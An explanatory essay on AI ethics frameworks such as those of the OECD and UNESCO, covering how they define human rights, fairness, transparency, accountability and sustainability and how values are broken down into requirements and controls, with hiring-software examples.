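# Human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability and sustainability in AI ethics frameworks, and whether such values can govern

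## What AI ethics frameworks are and which values recur in them

An AI ethics framework is a document that sets out how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Most frameworks start with a short list of values and add some guidance on acting on them. Governments, companies, universities, professional associations, charities and international organisations all write them. Some are barely a page on a corporate website, while UNESCO's runs to more than forty pages and covers topics ranging from data policy to gender. Five values recur in the international texts: human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability and sustainability.

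Most AI ethics frameworks are recent. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covers 84 of them, 88% of which came out after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) covers 200, including 61 from 2018.

Corrêa and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the frameworks appeared when they did because the technology had spread faster than anyone's understanding of it. After a deep neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, firms began using similar systems in sensitive areas, and scandals followed. In 2016 journalists reported on COMPAS, software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and the public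 learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data for political advertising without consent. Corrêa and colleagues add that companies quickly turned to self-regulation because they saw demands for regulation coming.

A second wave of frameworks followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *The fragmentation of responsible AI* (Guy, Cox and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 statements and found that 62 dated from 2023 or later, though it sampled only policies still current in May 2024, which favours newer ones. New frameworks are still appearing, and the OECD added an entry for *Egypt's National Generative AI Guidelines* (2026) to its policy database in March 2026.

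### The main international texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, was the first intergovernmental organisation to adopt an AI ethics framework, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (May 2019). Its Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more broadly in May 2024, adding among other things an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. The Recommendation now has 47 adherents. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry it out.

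In June 2019, at their summit in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies "welcomed" a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. These principles are not binding either.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a far wider membership. Its General Conference, which includes all member states, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021, and the printed edition appeared the next year. The Conference recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other means.

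The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. No legislature adopted the guidelines, and they are not binding. The EU's binding law on AI is the AI Act, a separate instrument that entered into force on 1 August 2024 (*Ethics Without Teeth*, 2026).

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote a treaty instead. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

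All of these texts except that treaty and the EU's AI Act are soft law, meaning norms that states or organisations agree to without being legally bound by them. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe, stresses that soft law can still persuade, and can influence decisions much as binding law does. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of their 200 documents as soft law, and even among the documents issued by governments, fewer than a fifth proposed anything legally binding.

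Soft law sometimes becomes binding. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe and the United States, among others, now use its definition of an AI system in their laws, regulations or guidance. But a definition is much easier to copy into a statute than a commitment to fairness.

### From a value to a control

Nobody can act on a value alone. Suppose an employer wants to be fair and uses an AI system that reads job applications and selects people for interview. It still has to take several steps to get from the value of fairness to what its recruiters do each day.

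| Step | What it is | In the screening of job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something people hold to be worth protecting or promoting | Fairness |
| Principle | A general statement that a value should guide action | "We select applicants fairly" |
| Requirement | A more specific demand that someone derives from the principle | Applicants can contest a decision |
| Rule | A norm that fixes its conditions in advance, so that applying it takes little judgement | If an applicant objects within 30 days, a second recruiter reviews the application within two weeks |
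| Control | A documented measure that an auditor can check | A log of every objection, with the date, the reviewer's name and the outcome |

Operationalisation is the usual name for turning an abstract value into requirements, controls or measures that people can act on and check. UNESCO presents its principles as a step in this process, since they "unpack the values underlying them more concretely".

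The international texts reach about the third step. The OECD wants people adversely affected by an AI system to get the information they need to challenge its output. UNESCO goes a little further and asks that individuals be able to turn to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. Neither organisation sets a deadline or prescribes a log, so a legislator, a standards body or the employer has to set those requirements.

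Each step from value to practice also involves a choice that the previous step does not settle. The same principle of fair selection could have led the employer to adopt equal interview rates for men and women instead of a right to object. And an employer can keep a flawless log even if its reviewers approve every rejection without reading it. Much of the argument over whether values can govern is about how much of a value is lost in these steps.

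### Counting the values

Several research teams have looked for shared values by recording what large numbers of frameworks mention. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of their 84 documents into eleven principles. In early 2020 Ienca and Vayena applied the same scheme to 116 documents, excluding those from intergovernmental organisations such as the OECD. Neither study found a principle that appeared in every document.

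| Theme | Jobin and colleagues: mentions in 84 documents | Ienca and Vayena: mentions in 116 documents | Some of the terms that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 101 | explainability, disclosure, communication, "showing" |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 97 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Responsibility | 60 | 79 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
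| Sustainability | 14 | 20 | environment, energy, resources |
| Human rights | no separate category | 62 | explicit calls to promote human rights or prevent their violation |

The proportions hardly changed between the two studies, as one would expect, since the second team drew on the first team's list. Transparency was at 87% in both studies and sustainability at 17%.

Other samples give somewhat different results. Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard chose only 36 prominent documents so that they could compare them side by side, and grouped the contents into eight themes. Corrêa and colleagues report that fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, accountability in 97% and transparency in 94%. In their own review, Corrêa and colleagues used 17 principles and again found that transparency was the most common. They also found that only 27% of the documents they reviewed offered practical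 tools, such as self-assessment surveys or software for reducing bias.

These counts are out of date, because most of the documents in them predate generative AI. The newest count, by Guy and colleagues, covers 80 statements from 66 organisations that shape AI practice in Britain, from the United Nations to individual universities and law firms. Transparency still appeared most often, in 61 of the 80 statements, followed by privacy in 56, risk in 52 and fairness in 51. Only four mentioned workers losing their jobs to AI.

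Of the 16 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies, 14 mentioned human rights and 13 mentioned sustainability. Both were uncommon in most other sectors, including technology companies. On this evidence, the full set of five values seems characteristic of governments and intergovernmental bodies, while transparency and fairness have much wider support.

Fjeld and colleagues found nearly the opposite for human rights. In their sample, 88% of the company documents (seven of eight) referred to them, against 46% of the governmental ones (six of thirteen). These numbers are small, and the companies were all prominent enough to make a short list. Neither sample can settle who cares more about human rights, and it is safer to conclude that the answer depends heavily on whose documents a study includes.

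### Shared words, different meanings

Counting how often frameworks mention a value gives good evidence of what their writers think they have to address, and can also expose gaps. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, an analysis of 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022, found labour rights in 19.5% of them and children's rights in 6%.

It is much weaker evidence of agreement, partly because the way researchers sort the guidelines produces some of it. Jobin and colleagues' scheme can count both a guideline on wheelchair-friendly interfaces and one on statistical bias towards "justice and fairness". Guy and colleagues criticise the earlier studies for this and split the material into 31 principles instead. The number of principles in the field therefore depends a good deal on who is counting, with totals of 8, 11, 17 and 31. The degree of consensus also depends on the reviewer. *Bridging Ethical Principles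 and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares earlier reviews, in which the number of principles the documents converge on ranges from three to ten.

The coding is not very precise either. When Guy and colleagues had a third person recode 13 of their documents, the new coding matched the original 73% of the time. They call that a good score given the difficulty of the task, and perhaps it is, but small differences between percentages still deserve little weight. Headline figures can also mislead. *Ethics Without Teeth* reports "universal adoption" of accountability, at 100%, across 54 declarations, yet only 63% of the European declarations in the same study name it. The 100% seems to be the share of regions where more than half of the declarations mention the principle, which is a much easier standard to meet.

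More than a third of the documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample come from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country is represented on its own. Each document also counts once, whether a small firm posted it on its website or the member states of an international organisation negotiated it.

Two documents can use the same word for different requirements. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines differ in how they interpret each principle, why they consider it important, whom or what they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. Transparency is the most common principle, but some issuers want companies to publish source code, others want them to disclose a system's limits, and others want outside audits. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed the audits, while technical fixes came mainly from the private sector. An employer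 with a screening system could meet only one of these demands and still call itself transparent.

The meaning of accountability also varies. Most of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues read hold developers accountable, but some also include users, and a few include the algorithms "themselves". Corrêa and colleagues cite a sharper contrast on privacy, which they take from Fjeld and colleagues. A 2018 Chinese white paper treats AI as a way to obtain more information about people than they have consented to share, whereas an Indian discussion paper calls for the public to understand enough to give real consent. A tally of mentions counts both papers as favouring privacy.

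Organisations can easily agree on a word like "fairness" because hardly any would endorse unfairness, and each can later define the word in whatever way suits it. Guy and colleagues speak of "a consensus of terms without any real conceptual consensus", and suspect that some actors define the vaguer terms to fit their interests. Corrêa and colleagues also report a more charitable reading, that principles may be an early stage of regulation, a way to open the discussion before anyone can write good rules. Ienca and Vayena lean towards this reading. They take the most common principles as a guide to what binding law should address first, but insist that policymakers must clear up the ambiguities before the principles can govern.

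People disagree about whether such values can govern AI. Many engineers, auditors and standards bodies think they can, if each value is broken down into requirements and controls that someone can check. Others would rely instead on human rights law, which already has treaties, courts and decades of case law. A third group holds that acting on a value takes judgement about the case at hand, which no set of controls can replace. Sceptics think that statements of value do not govern at all, because nobody enforces them and the organisations that issue them can interpret them as they like.

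## How the frameworks define the five values

Whether values can govern depends partly on how the frameworks define them. The OECD's and UNESCO's texts are the best sources for these definitions because so many governments have endorsed them.

The OECD has five "values-based principles". UNESCO has four values and ten principles, and it counts human rights as a value but fairness, transparency, accountability and sustainability as principles. This distinction matters little, because UNESCO considers all of them desirable in themselves.

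The more important difference between the frameworks is whom they address. The OECD addresses most of its demands to "AI actors", the people and organisations that play an active role in the life of an AI system, including those that deploy or operate it. Its term "stakeholders" covers everyone involved in or affected by AI. When an employer screens job applicants with AI, the employer and the software vendor are AI actors, while the applicants are only stakeholders. UNESCO mainly addresses its member states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, but also offers "ethical guidance" to everyone else who builds or uses AI.

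The OECD avoided the word "ethics" in its principles because ethics vary from culture to culture, according to *Evolving with innovation*, its blog post on the 2024 revision. By contrast, the post describes terms like fairness and transparency as "actionable, clear standards", though some of the terms fit that description better than others.

### Human rights

International law already sets out human rights, so neither organisation had to invent this value. UNESCO lists the main declarations and treaties in the preamble to its framework, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to the 2006 convention on the rights of persons with disabilities. The list includes a 1958 convention on discrimination in employment and occupation, which is directly relevant to who gets a job interview.

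UNESCO treats human dignity as the foundation of all these rights, and explains it as the equal worth of every person regardless of race, gender, age, religion and so on. It rules out treating people as objects when they deal with AI systems. The OECD only lists dignity alongside other values. This difference could matter if, for example, an employer uses a system that scores applicants' faces in video interviews and works equally well for everyone. An applicant could appeal to dignity to object that the employer is treating her as a thing to measure, even if she cannot name a more specific right that it has violated. But UNESCO does not explain what counts as treating someone as an object, so the employer can just as easily disagree.

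The OECD's list has a different problem because it mixes legal rights with broader aims. It asks AI actors to respect "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values", and then adds that "these include" non-discrimination, privacy, diversity, fairness, social justice and labour rights, among others. Non-discrimination is a treaty right, but diversity and social justice are aims that most people approve of and that an individual could rarely take to court. An employer cannot tell from the list which items the law already requires of it. The OECD explains in a note on the principle that by human rights it means those in the Universal Declaration, but it does not separate the other items into rights and aims.

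Both texts are also unclear about who owes these rights to whom. Human rights treaties bind states. If a government lets employers discriminate, a complaint under the treaty is against the government, which normally meets its obligation by passing and enforcing laws that bind employers. The OECD and UNESCO texts instead address companies directly. UNESCO says that the private sector "must respect human rights instruments and frameworks", which is strong language for a document that states apply voluntarily. A company could read this as a reminder of its duties under national law, or as a moral demand that goes beyond them.

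The frameworks also use different verbs. The OECD asks AI actors to respect human rights, while UNESCO asks both states and AI actors to respect, protect and promote them. Lawyers usually take respecting a right to mean not violating it, and protecting a right to mean stopping others from violating it. It is clear enough what an employer must do to respect its applicants' right to equal treatment, but much less clear how it could protect them from other employers, which is normally a government's job.

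UNESCO's test for limiting a right also fits governments better than companies. Any limitation must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary, proportionate and consistent with the state's international obligations. An employer that wants to search applicants' social media accounts can ask whether the search is necessary, but it must first decide what the search is for, and UNESCO does not list acceptable aims.

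The OECD (2024) reviewed how countries had put its principles into practice and found that they had responded to this principle mainly with non-binding guidelines. The Netherlands went further by requiring its public authorities to complete a fundamental rights assessment when they use algorithms. Human rights law clearly applies in that case, because the state is itself the AI actor. For businesses, the OECD has published separate guidance on due diligence, which is part of a longer-running debate about companies' human rights duties.

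### Fairness

The OECD does not define fairness. The word appears in the heading of its human rights principle and in that principle's list of values, alongside diversity and social justice. Four of the OECD's five principles cover much of what other organisations would call fairness. The human rights principle covers non-discrimination, inclusive growth covers reducing inequalities, transparency covers the information people need to challenge an output, and accountability covers the risk of "harmful bias".

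The OECD added the word "harmful" in 2024 so that its principles would not seem to condemn all bias. This is sensible, since a screening system has to favour people who can do the job. But the OECD's first example of harmful bias is bias that leads to "unfairness", a term it has not explained. An employer therefore has to decide for itself whether its system's preference for graduates is harmful.

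UNESCO gives fairness its own principle and makes three different demands under it. The first is non-discrimination, which means AI actors should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing or perpetuating discriminatory or biased outcomes. The second is access to the benefits of AI for people of all ages and languages, people with disabilities, and rural areas as well as cities. The third is fair procedure, for which UNESCO wants an effective remedy for anyone who suffers discrimination or a biased algorithmic decision.

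AI actors are responsible for non-discrimination, while states are largely responsible for access. UNESCO adds that the most technologically advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced. But UNESCO does not name anyone who has to provide the remedy. This is a serious gap for an applicant with a grievance, who needs to know whether to write to the employer, the vendor or a public authority.

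An employer can also meet one demand and fail another. Its hiring system might select men and women at equal rates but accept applications only through an app that blind people cannot use. Or the system might allow everyone to apply and appeal but still mark down older applicants for no good reason.

Even non-discrimination on its own is ambiguous. An employer could aim to interview equal shares of men and women, or to use a system that predicts job performance equally well for both. These aims can conflict, and computer scientists have turned them and several others into formal criteria. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO chooses between them. UNESCO asks AI actors to make "all reasonable efforts", so an employer who tried hard but still ended up with a biased system could fairly claim to have done what UNESCO asked.

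Other guidelines give the word even more meanings. Ryan and Stahl, in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (2021), sorted the contents of 91 guidelines and placed 16 terms under justice and fairness, among them equity, consistency, plurality, reversibility and redress. Transparency had eight terms, while responsibility and sustainability had four each. They deliberately kept near-synonyms separate, so the 16 terms probably cover fewer than 16 ideas, but reversing a decision and treating people consistently plainly differ.

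The OECD post argues that countries with different cultures and economies need room to adapt the principles, which is a reason to leave the definition open. Fairness in hiring, for example, may well require different things in Norway and Brazil. The drawback is that two countries can adopt opposite rules on hiring and both cite the same principle.

### Transparency

Transparency can mean at least three things to a job applicant. She may learn that the employer uses AI to screen applications. She may learn how the system works, for instance what data the vendor trained it on and how often it makes mistakes. Or she may learn why it rejected her.

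The OECD asks AI actors to make people aware when they are interacting with AI, including at work, and to help them understand AI systems in general, including what the systems can and cannot do. "Where feasible and useful", AI actors should also give plain information about the data, factors or reasoning behind a particular output. The OECD's explanatory page *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* treats this last request as "explainability" and notes that the word "transparency" has several meanings.

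It is easy to provide one of the three without the others. An employer can write "we use AI in recruitment" on its careers page and disclose nothing more. A vendor can publish a detailed technical description of its software while the employer keeps quiet about using it. A recruiter can truthfully tell an applicant that she lacked a required certificate without mentioning that software made the decision.

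Governments have also legislated for them separately. According to the OECD review, employers in Ontario must tell their staff about electronic monitoring. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep open registers of how the city uses algorithms. Norway's Public Administration Act requires public bodies to explain decisions about specific individuals, partly so that people can appeal. An Amsterdam resident could find an algorithm in the register and still not know why it had flagged her case.

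UNESCO is stricter than the OECD about disclosure. It wants people to be "fully informed" whenever an AI system makes a decision or contributes to one. The OECD thinks disclosure should be proportionate to the importance of the interaction, and suggests that disclosure may become less useful or less feasible as AI spreads. This worry is reasonable, because if nearly every employer uses AI somewhere in recruitment, applicants learn very little from a notice that says so.

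The OECD and UNESCO also disagree about source code and datasets. The OECD says transparency does not generally require a company to share them, since they may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. UNESCO says companies may have to share them when human rights are seriously threatened. It does not specify who should receive them, and giving code to a regulator in confidence is very different from publishing it.

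UNESCO says a "meaningful explanation" should accompany any decision whose effects on the user are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. It is debatable whether this covers a rejected job application. An employer might consider the rejection minor because the applicant can apply elsewhere, but an applicant whom ten employers have rejected using the same software would disagree.

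What counts as an explanation is just as open. The OECD suggests several possibilities, including the main factors in a decision, the factor that determined it, or the reason why a similar-looking case turned out differently. For one rejected applicant these could be:

- "We considered your experience, your qualifications and your test score."
- "Your test score was below our minimum."
- "Another applicant with the same degree got an interview because she speaks Spanish."

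The second is much more useful than the first to someone who wants to challenge the result or do better next time. But the OECD leaves the choice to the company, which "may consider" any of them. It also warns that making a system explainable can make it less accurate, because the developer may have to cut the number of variables until a person can follow the reasoning, and that small firms may struggle with the expense.

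Ryan and Stahl point out that guidelines ask for transparency from the organisations behind a system as well as from the system itself, including about their aims in using AI. According to PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project that explains the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, the group wanted organisations to disclose why they deploy a system and how far it shapes their decisions. A job applicant might then learn that an employer bought the software mainly to halve the size of its recruitment team.

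The vocabulary is still unsettled. Algorithmic transparency has no universally accepted definition, according to OECD's *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025).

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens calls accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against". He wanted to know whether the institutions of the European Union answer to anyone, and needed a definition precise enough to test this. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

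A rejected applicant's case against an employer in an employment tribunal meets every part of Bovens's definition. The employer has to explain how it chose, and the tribunal can question the explanation, decide whether the employer broke the law, and order it to pay compensation.

The consequences need not be legal. Bovens counts a minister's resignation or the embarrassment of explaining oneself on television as consequences, and he includes ombudsmen among the forums, though many of them cannot impose penalties. He does not require that anyone suffer consequences, only that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

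This rules out several things that people often call accountability. A complete record of every score the employer's system produced would provide traceability and greatly help the tribunal, but the employer is not accountable to anyone unless someone can demand the record and act on it. Publishing the record would not be enough either. Bovens considers transparency very important for accountability, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what the actor did.

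People also use "accountability" as praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a mechanism, the relationship with a forum, from accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act openly, fairly and responsibly. He cites a survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, in which 50 to 70 bills per two-year term had "accountability" in the title and most of them hardly used the word again. Bovens finds both concepts useful, but the virtue is much harder to assess, since people disagree about how an accountable organisation behaves.

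The OECD's definition covers the actor's side of Bovens's accountability relationship fairly well but leaves out the other side. It says AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks throughout a system's life. Its explanatory page, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, adds that they should be able to demonstrate all this, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits "where justified". But the OECD does not say to whom they should demonstrate it, who decides whether an audit is justified, or what happens if they fail the audit.

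UNESCO gets somewhat closer. It calls for oversight, audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers, and says responsibility should always be traceable to a person or an existing legal entity. This rules out the idea, found in a few frameworks, that an algorithm could be accountable. The staff member whom UNESCO wants to review contested decisions is a forum of sorts, able to ask questions and pass judgement. But the reviewer also works for the employer, and a junior recruiter, for example, is unlikely to be able to impose consequences on the company.

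The OECD distinguishes accountability from responsibility and liability. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between someone and an outcome, whether or not the law is involved. Liability generally refers to the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. If the vendor trained the screening system on the CVs of past employees, nearly all of them men, and the system now marks women down, the vendor is responsible in the sense that it caused the problem. The employer may be liable if the law penalises employers for discriminatory hiring whatever software they used. Accountability depends on who has to answer to whom. The employer may have to answer to a tribunal, and the vendor perhaps only to the employer.

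UNESCO does not separate these ideas. Its principle is called "Responsibility and accountability", and its key sentence is about "ethical responsibility and liability". Translation may blur them further. Bovens noted in 2007 that French, Spanish, German, Japanese and other languages had no exact equivalent of "accountability" and did not distinguish it from responsibility. French is one of the OECD's two official languages, so one of the two official versions of its Recommendation is in a language that, by his account, had no exact equivalent for the name of the fifth principle.

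The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides accountability into answerability and auditability, and wants an unbroken chain of people who can justify a decision. The European expert group, as quoted in PANELFIT's *Accountability*, wanted accountability mechanisms both before and after a system comes into use. For Bovens, accountability comes mainly after the fact, although he adds that the prospect of having to answer for an action can prevent it.

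### Sustainability

*Sustainable AI* (van Wynsberghe, 2021) distinguishes AI for sustainability from the sustainability of AI. AI for sustainability means using AI for environmental or social ends, such as bringing clean electricity to more people. The sustainability of AI concerns the environmental impact of AI itself, including the energy needed to train and run it. Van Wynsberghe argues that people who work on AI for sustainability tend to ignore this impact, and that they should not count a project as sustainable until they have accounted for it.

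She applies this to tasks such as hiring, arguing that policymakers should consider forbidding the adaptation of large language models for them because the environmental impact is too great for what she calls a "menial" and ethically problematic use. The argument depends heavily on the size of that impact. She relied on a handful of estimates from around 2019 and said that researchers needed more studies to confirm or refute them. Models and hardware have changed enormously since then, so the old estimates cannot settle whether a particular screening system justifies its electricity use. Her distinction has held up better, and Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe, in *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, still describe AI both as a tool for sustainable development and as unsustainable in itself.

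Sustainability also has a wider social sense, which comes from "sustainable development". The World Commission on Environment and Development defined this as development that meets today's needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Van Wynsberghe explains that sustainable development is usually said to have economic, social and environmental sides. An employer could therefore describe its screening system as sustainable because it brings jobs to a poor region, even if the system wastes electricity.

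The OECD mostly uses the wider sense of sustainability. Its principle on "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" mentions creativity, inequality and under-represented groups as well as the natural environment. The page explaining it, *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (Principle 1.1)*, discusses how AI can help achieve the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals but does not mention AI's energy use. It recommends public dialogue to define the "beneficial outcomes" of AI rather than defining them itself.

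The OECD's 2024 review discussed energy, water and emissions, and interpreted the principle as endorsing energy-efficient AI. But its examples of what countries were doing for sustainable development were all AI for sustainability: German projects on environmental problems, Portuguese efforts against illegal fishing, and a European digital model of the Earth for simulating disasters and climate change. Governments seem to find it easier to fund new uses of AI than to limit the footprint of existing ones.

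UNESCO covers both senses more clearly, because it addresses the environment in both a value and a principle. Under its value of environmental flourishing, everyone involved in an AI system should reduce the system's environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. Its principle of sustainability also covers human, social, cultural and economic effects, and UNESCO calls for continuous assessment of all these effects against "a set of constantly evolving goals". UNESCO sets no limit on emissions and does not name anyone to carry out the assessment.

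The OECD is vaguer still about who has to act. It addresses most of its principles to AI actors, but this one to all stakeholders. Read literally, the principle gives a rejected applicant the same duty of responsible stewardship as the vendor who built the system. Many of the people owed this duty are not yet born, so they can do little if it is neglected.

### What the OECD changed in 2024

The revision was largely a response to generative AI, and it changed the five values unevenly.

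| Value | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Under the heading "Human-centred values and fairness" | Heading now names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy as well as fairness; text adds misinformation and misuse |
| Fairness | AI actors should address risks of "bias" | AI actors should address risks of "harmful bias" |
| Transparency | Plain information on factors and logic, so that people can challenge an outcome | Adds capabilities, limitations and sources of data; plain information on a particular output now "where feasible and useful" |
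| Accountability | One sentence | Adds traceability, risk management and responsible business conduct |
| Sustainability | Mentions "sustainable development" and "protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" |

The OECD also added to its safety principle that there should be ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

Under the OECD's revised transparency principle, AI actors have more to explain, including where the data came from, but a company that finds its own system hard to explain also has a better excuse for not doing so. The current text calls for plain, easy-to-understand information only "where feasible and useful", a qualification that was not in the 2019 text. The 2019 text also tied such information to the right to challenge an outcome. People who want to challenge an output should still receive information that enables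 them to do so, but the text no longer says that this information should be plain.

The accountability principle grew the most, partly because the OECD moved traceability and risk management into it from the safety principle. The OECD had concluded that both apply to all the principles. The European expert group had put traceability under transparency, which suggests that the boundaries between these values are loose. AI actors have more to do under the longer accountability principle, but it still does not mention anyone they have to answer to.

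The OECD called the change to sustainability a "minor addition", which seems right. The old text already mentioned the planet and natural environments, and the new one names environmental sustainability as an aim but includes no call to measure or reduce anything.

### Five values of different kinds

The five values are not the same sort of thing, and this affects what it could mean to comply with them.

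A human right is a legal entitlement that belongs to a particular person. An employer that unlawfully discriminates against one applicant has wronged her even if it treated the other 999 well. Complying with human rights means not violating them, and courts have long experience of deciding case by case whether a violation has occurred.

Fairness overlaps with human rights where it concerns discrimination, but it is a broader ideal about how to distribute things and make decisions. An unfair distribution is usually visible only across many people. An auditor cannot tell from one rejection letter whether a system favours men, and has to collect results for a large group of applicants and decide what to compare. A fair procedure is easier to check in a single case, because an applicant either had a chance to object or did not, but it can still produce badly skewed results.

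Transparency is mostly a means to other ends. UNESCO calls it "often" an essential precondition for protecting human rights and for making liability work. If so, what matters is whether the information serves those ends. An employer that sends every applicant sixty pages of technical documentation has disclosed a great deal but probably hasn't helped anyone contest a rejection. Some people would object that transparency is more than a means, because an employer owes applicants honest reasons as a matter of respect, even when they can't act on those reasons. On that view, the employer complies by giving a truthful explanation and doesn't have to show that it helped.

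Under Bovens's definition, accountability is a relationship, so an employer cannot achieve it alone, however good its records are. There must also be a body, such as a tribunal, regulator or trade union, that can question the employer and act on the answers. An auditor therefore needs to check whether such a body exists as well as read the employer's files.

Sustainability is a long-term goal that depends on many people's actions together, and no single screening system will make much difference to the climate. Somebody would have to set an overall limit and divide it up before anyone could say whether one employer had complied, and neither the OECD nor UNESCO attempts this. An employer might cut its system's electricity use by a tenth and report the saving honestly, but nobody could tell it whether that was enough.

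## The view that values can be broken down into requirements and controls

Many designers, standards bodies and auditors would agree that fairness and sustainability, as the OECD and UNESCO define them, are too vague to govern anything. They see this as a reason to keep working on the definitions, as engineers already do with safety. A ship inspector checks the hull, the lifeboats and the date of the last fire drill, because nobody can inspect a ship for safety in general. On this view, fairness in hiring also needs to be broken down into things that an auditor can check.

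The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) makes the practical case for breaking values down. The group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation, argued that when principles are vague, developers do not know what to build, watchdogs have nothing to measure, and policymakers do not know how to write a rule that protects people without blocking useful products.

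Specific requirements can also attract wider agreement than the values behind them. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that people can agree on requirements for a technology while still disagreeing somewhat about which values matter and why. A trade union might want a person to review every contested rejection because it believes applicants deserve that respect, while an employer might want the same review because it fears losing good candidates. They can introduce the review without first agreeing on what fairness is.

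### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 as a tool for designers. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The norms state what it means to respect a value in a particular context, such as hiring, and the design requirements are specific enough to build to.

Designers can work through the hierarchy in either direction. Moving down is called specification, and it adds content that the level above did not contain. Designers can also start from a requirement and move up by asking what it is for. Suppose a vendor's software deletes applicants' names before scoring them. It does this to keep ethnicity out of the score, which is for the sake of non-discrimination, which is for the sake of fairness. A requirement may be pointless if nobody can say what it is for.

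Identifying the value behind a requirement is easier than deriving requirements from a value, because a requirement usually has a purpose that someone can name, while a value can be put into practice in many ways. To avoid discrimination, for example, an employer could delete names or test the scores for ethnic differences, but the test only works if the employer keeps some record of ethnicity.

Before designers specify a value, they also have to decide what they mean by it, a step van de Poel calls conceptualisation. He gives three conceptions of privacy and applies them to a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users need a way to choose what they share and to change their minds. If it means that information should flow only where people would find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not an employer, the designers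 have to establish those norms before building them into the app.

People can therefore dispute a breakdown in several places. Van de Poel lists four, which are easy to find in hiring:

- **Relevance.** A vendor may think sustainability has nothing to do with screening software.
- **Relative importance.** An employer may care more about filling posts quickly than about explaining rejections.
- **Conception.** One manager may think fairness means ignoring sex, and another that it means correcting for past disadvantage.
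- **Specification.** Two managers who both want to correct for disadvantage may disagree about whether to change the scores or advertise the job more widely.

Supporters of the approach want people to have these disputes openly and about something definite, but do not claim to remove them. At a workshop on applying the hierarchy to Amsterdam's Tada values, a set of principles for digital technology, a participant suggested keeping every translation from value to requirement in a shared online document. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* explains that a proper record lets people account for the decisions they made. An applicant who reads such a record can object to a particular step, which is hard to do if the only statement available is "we select applicants fairly".

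### The VCIO model

Designers can use the values hierarchy to work out what to build, but it has no method for scoring the result. The AI Ethics Impact Group's VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables) provides one. A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates a value. People usually cannot observe directly whether a criterion is met, so they choose indicators, which are signs that it is. Observables are the possible findings for each indicator, ranked from best to worst.

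One of the group's criteria for transparency is disclosure of where the data came from. One indicator for this criterion is whether the developer has documented the data's origin. The best observable is comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, and the worst is no logging.

As in the values hierarchy, the lower levels do not follow from the higher ones, and the group regards each choice of criterion or indicator as partly a moral one. It gives the example of a lake where everyone wants good water quality, but people who drink the water want less phosphate in it than is best for the fish. The same phosphate reading can therefore be good for one and bad for the other, and measuring it more precisely does not settle whose needs should take priority.

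The group wanted to present the findings on a label like a fridge's energy efficiency label, with a grade from A to G for each of six values. It considered two ways to combine the observables. Averaging lets a good result make up for a bad one, as with school marks. With minimum requirements, one bad result lowers the grade however good the others are, as a bad phosphate level does in water quality ratings even when the salt level is good. The group preferred minimums because it considered every indicator necessary. A developer who checks for bias but does nothing about it has achieved no more than one who never checked. The drawback is that a developer gains little by exceeding the minimum on any single indicator.

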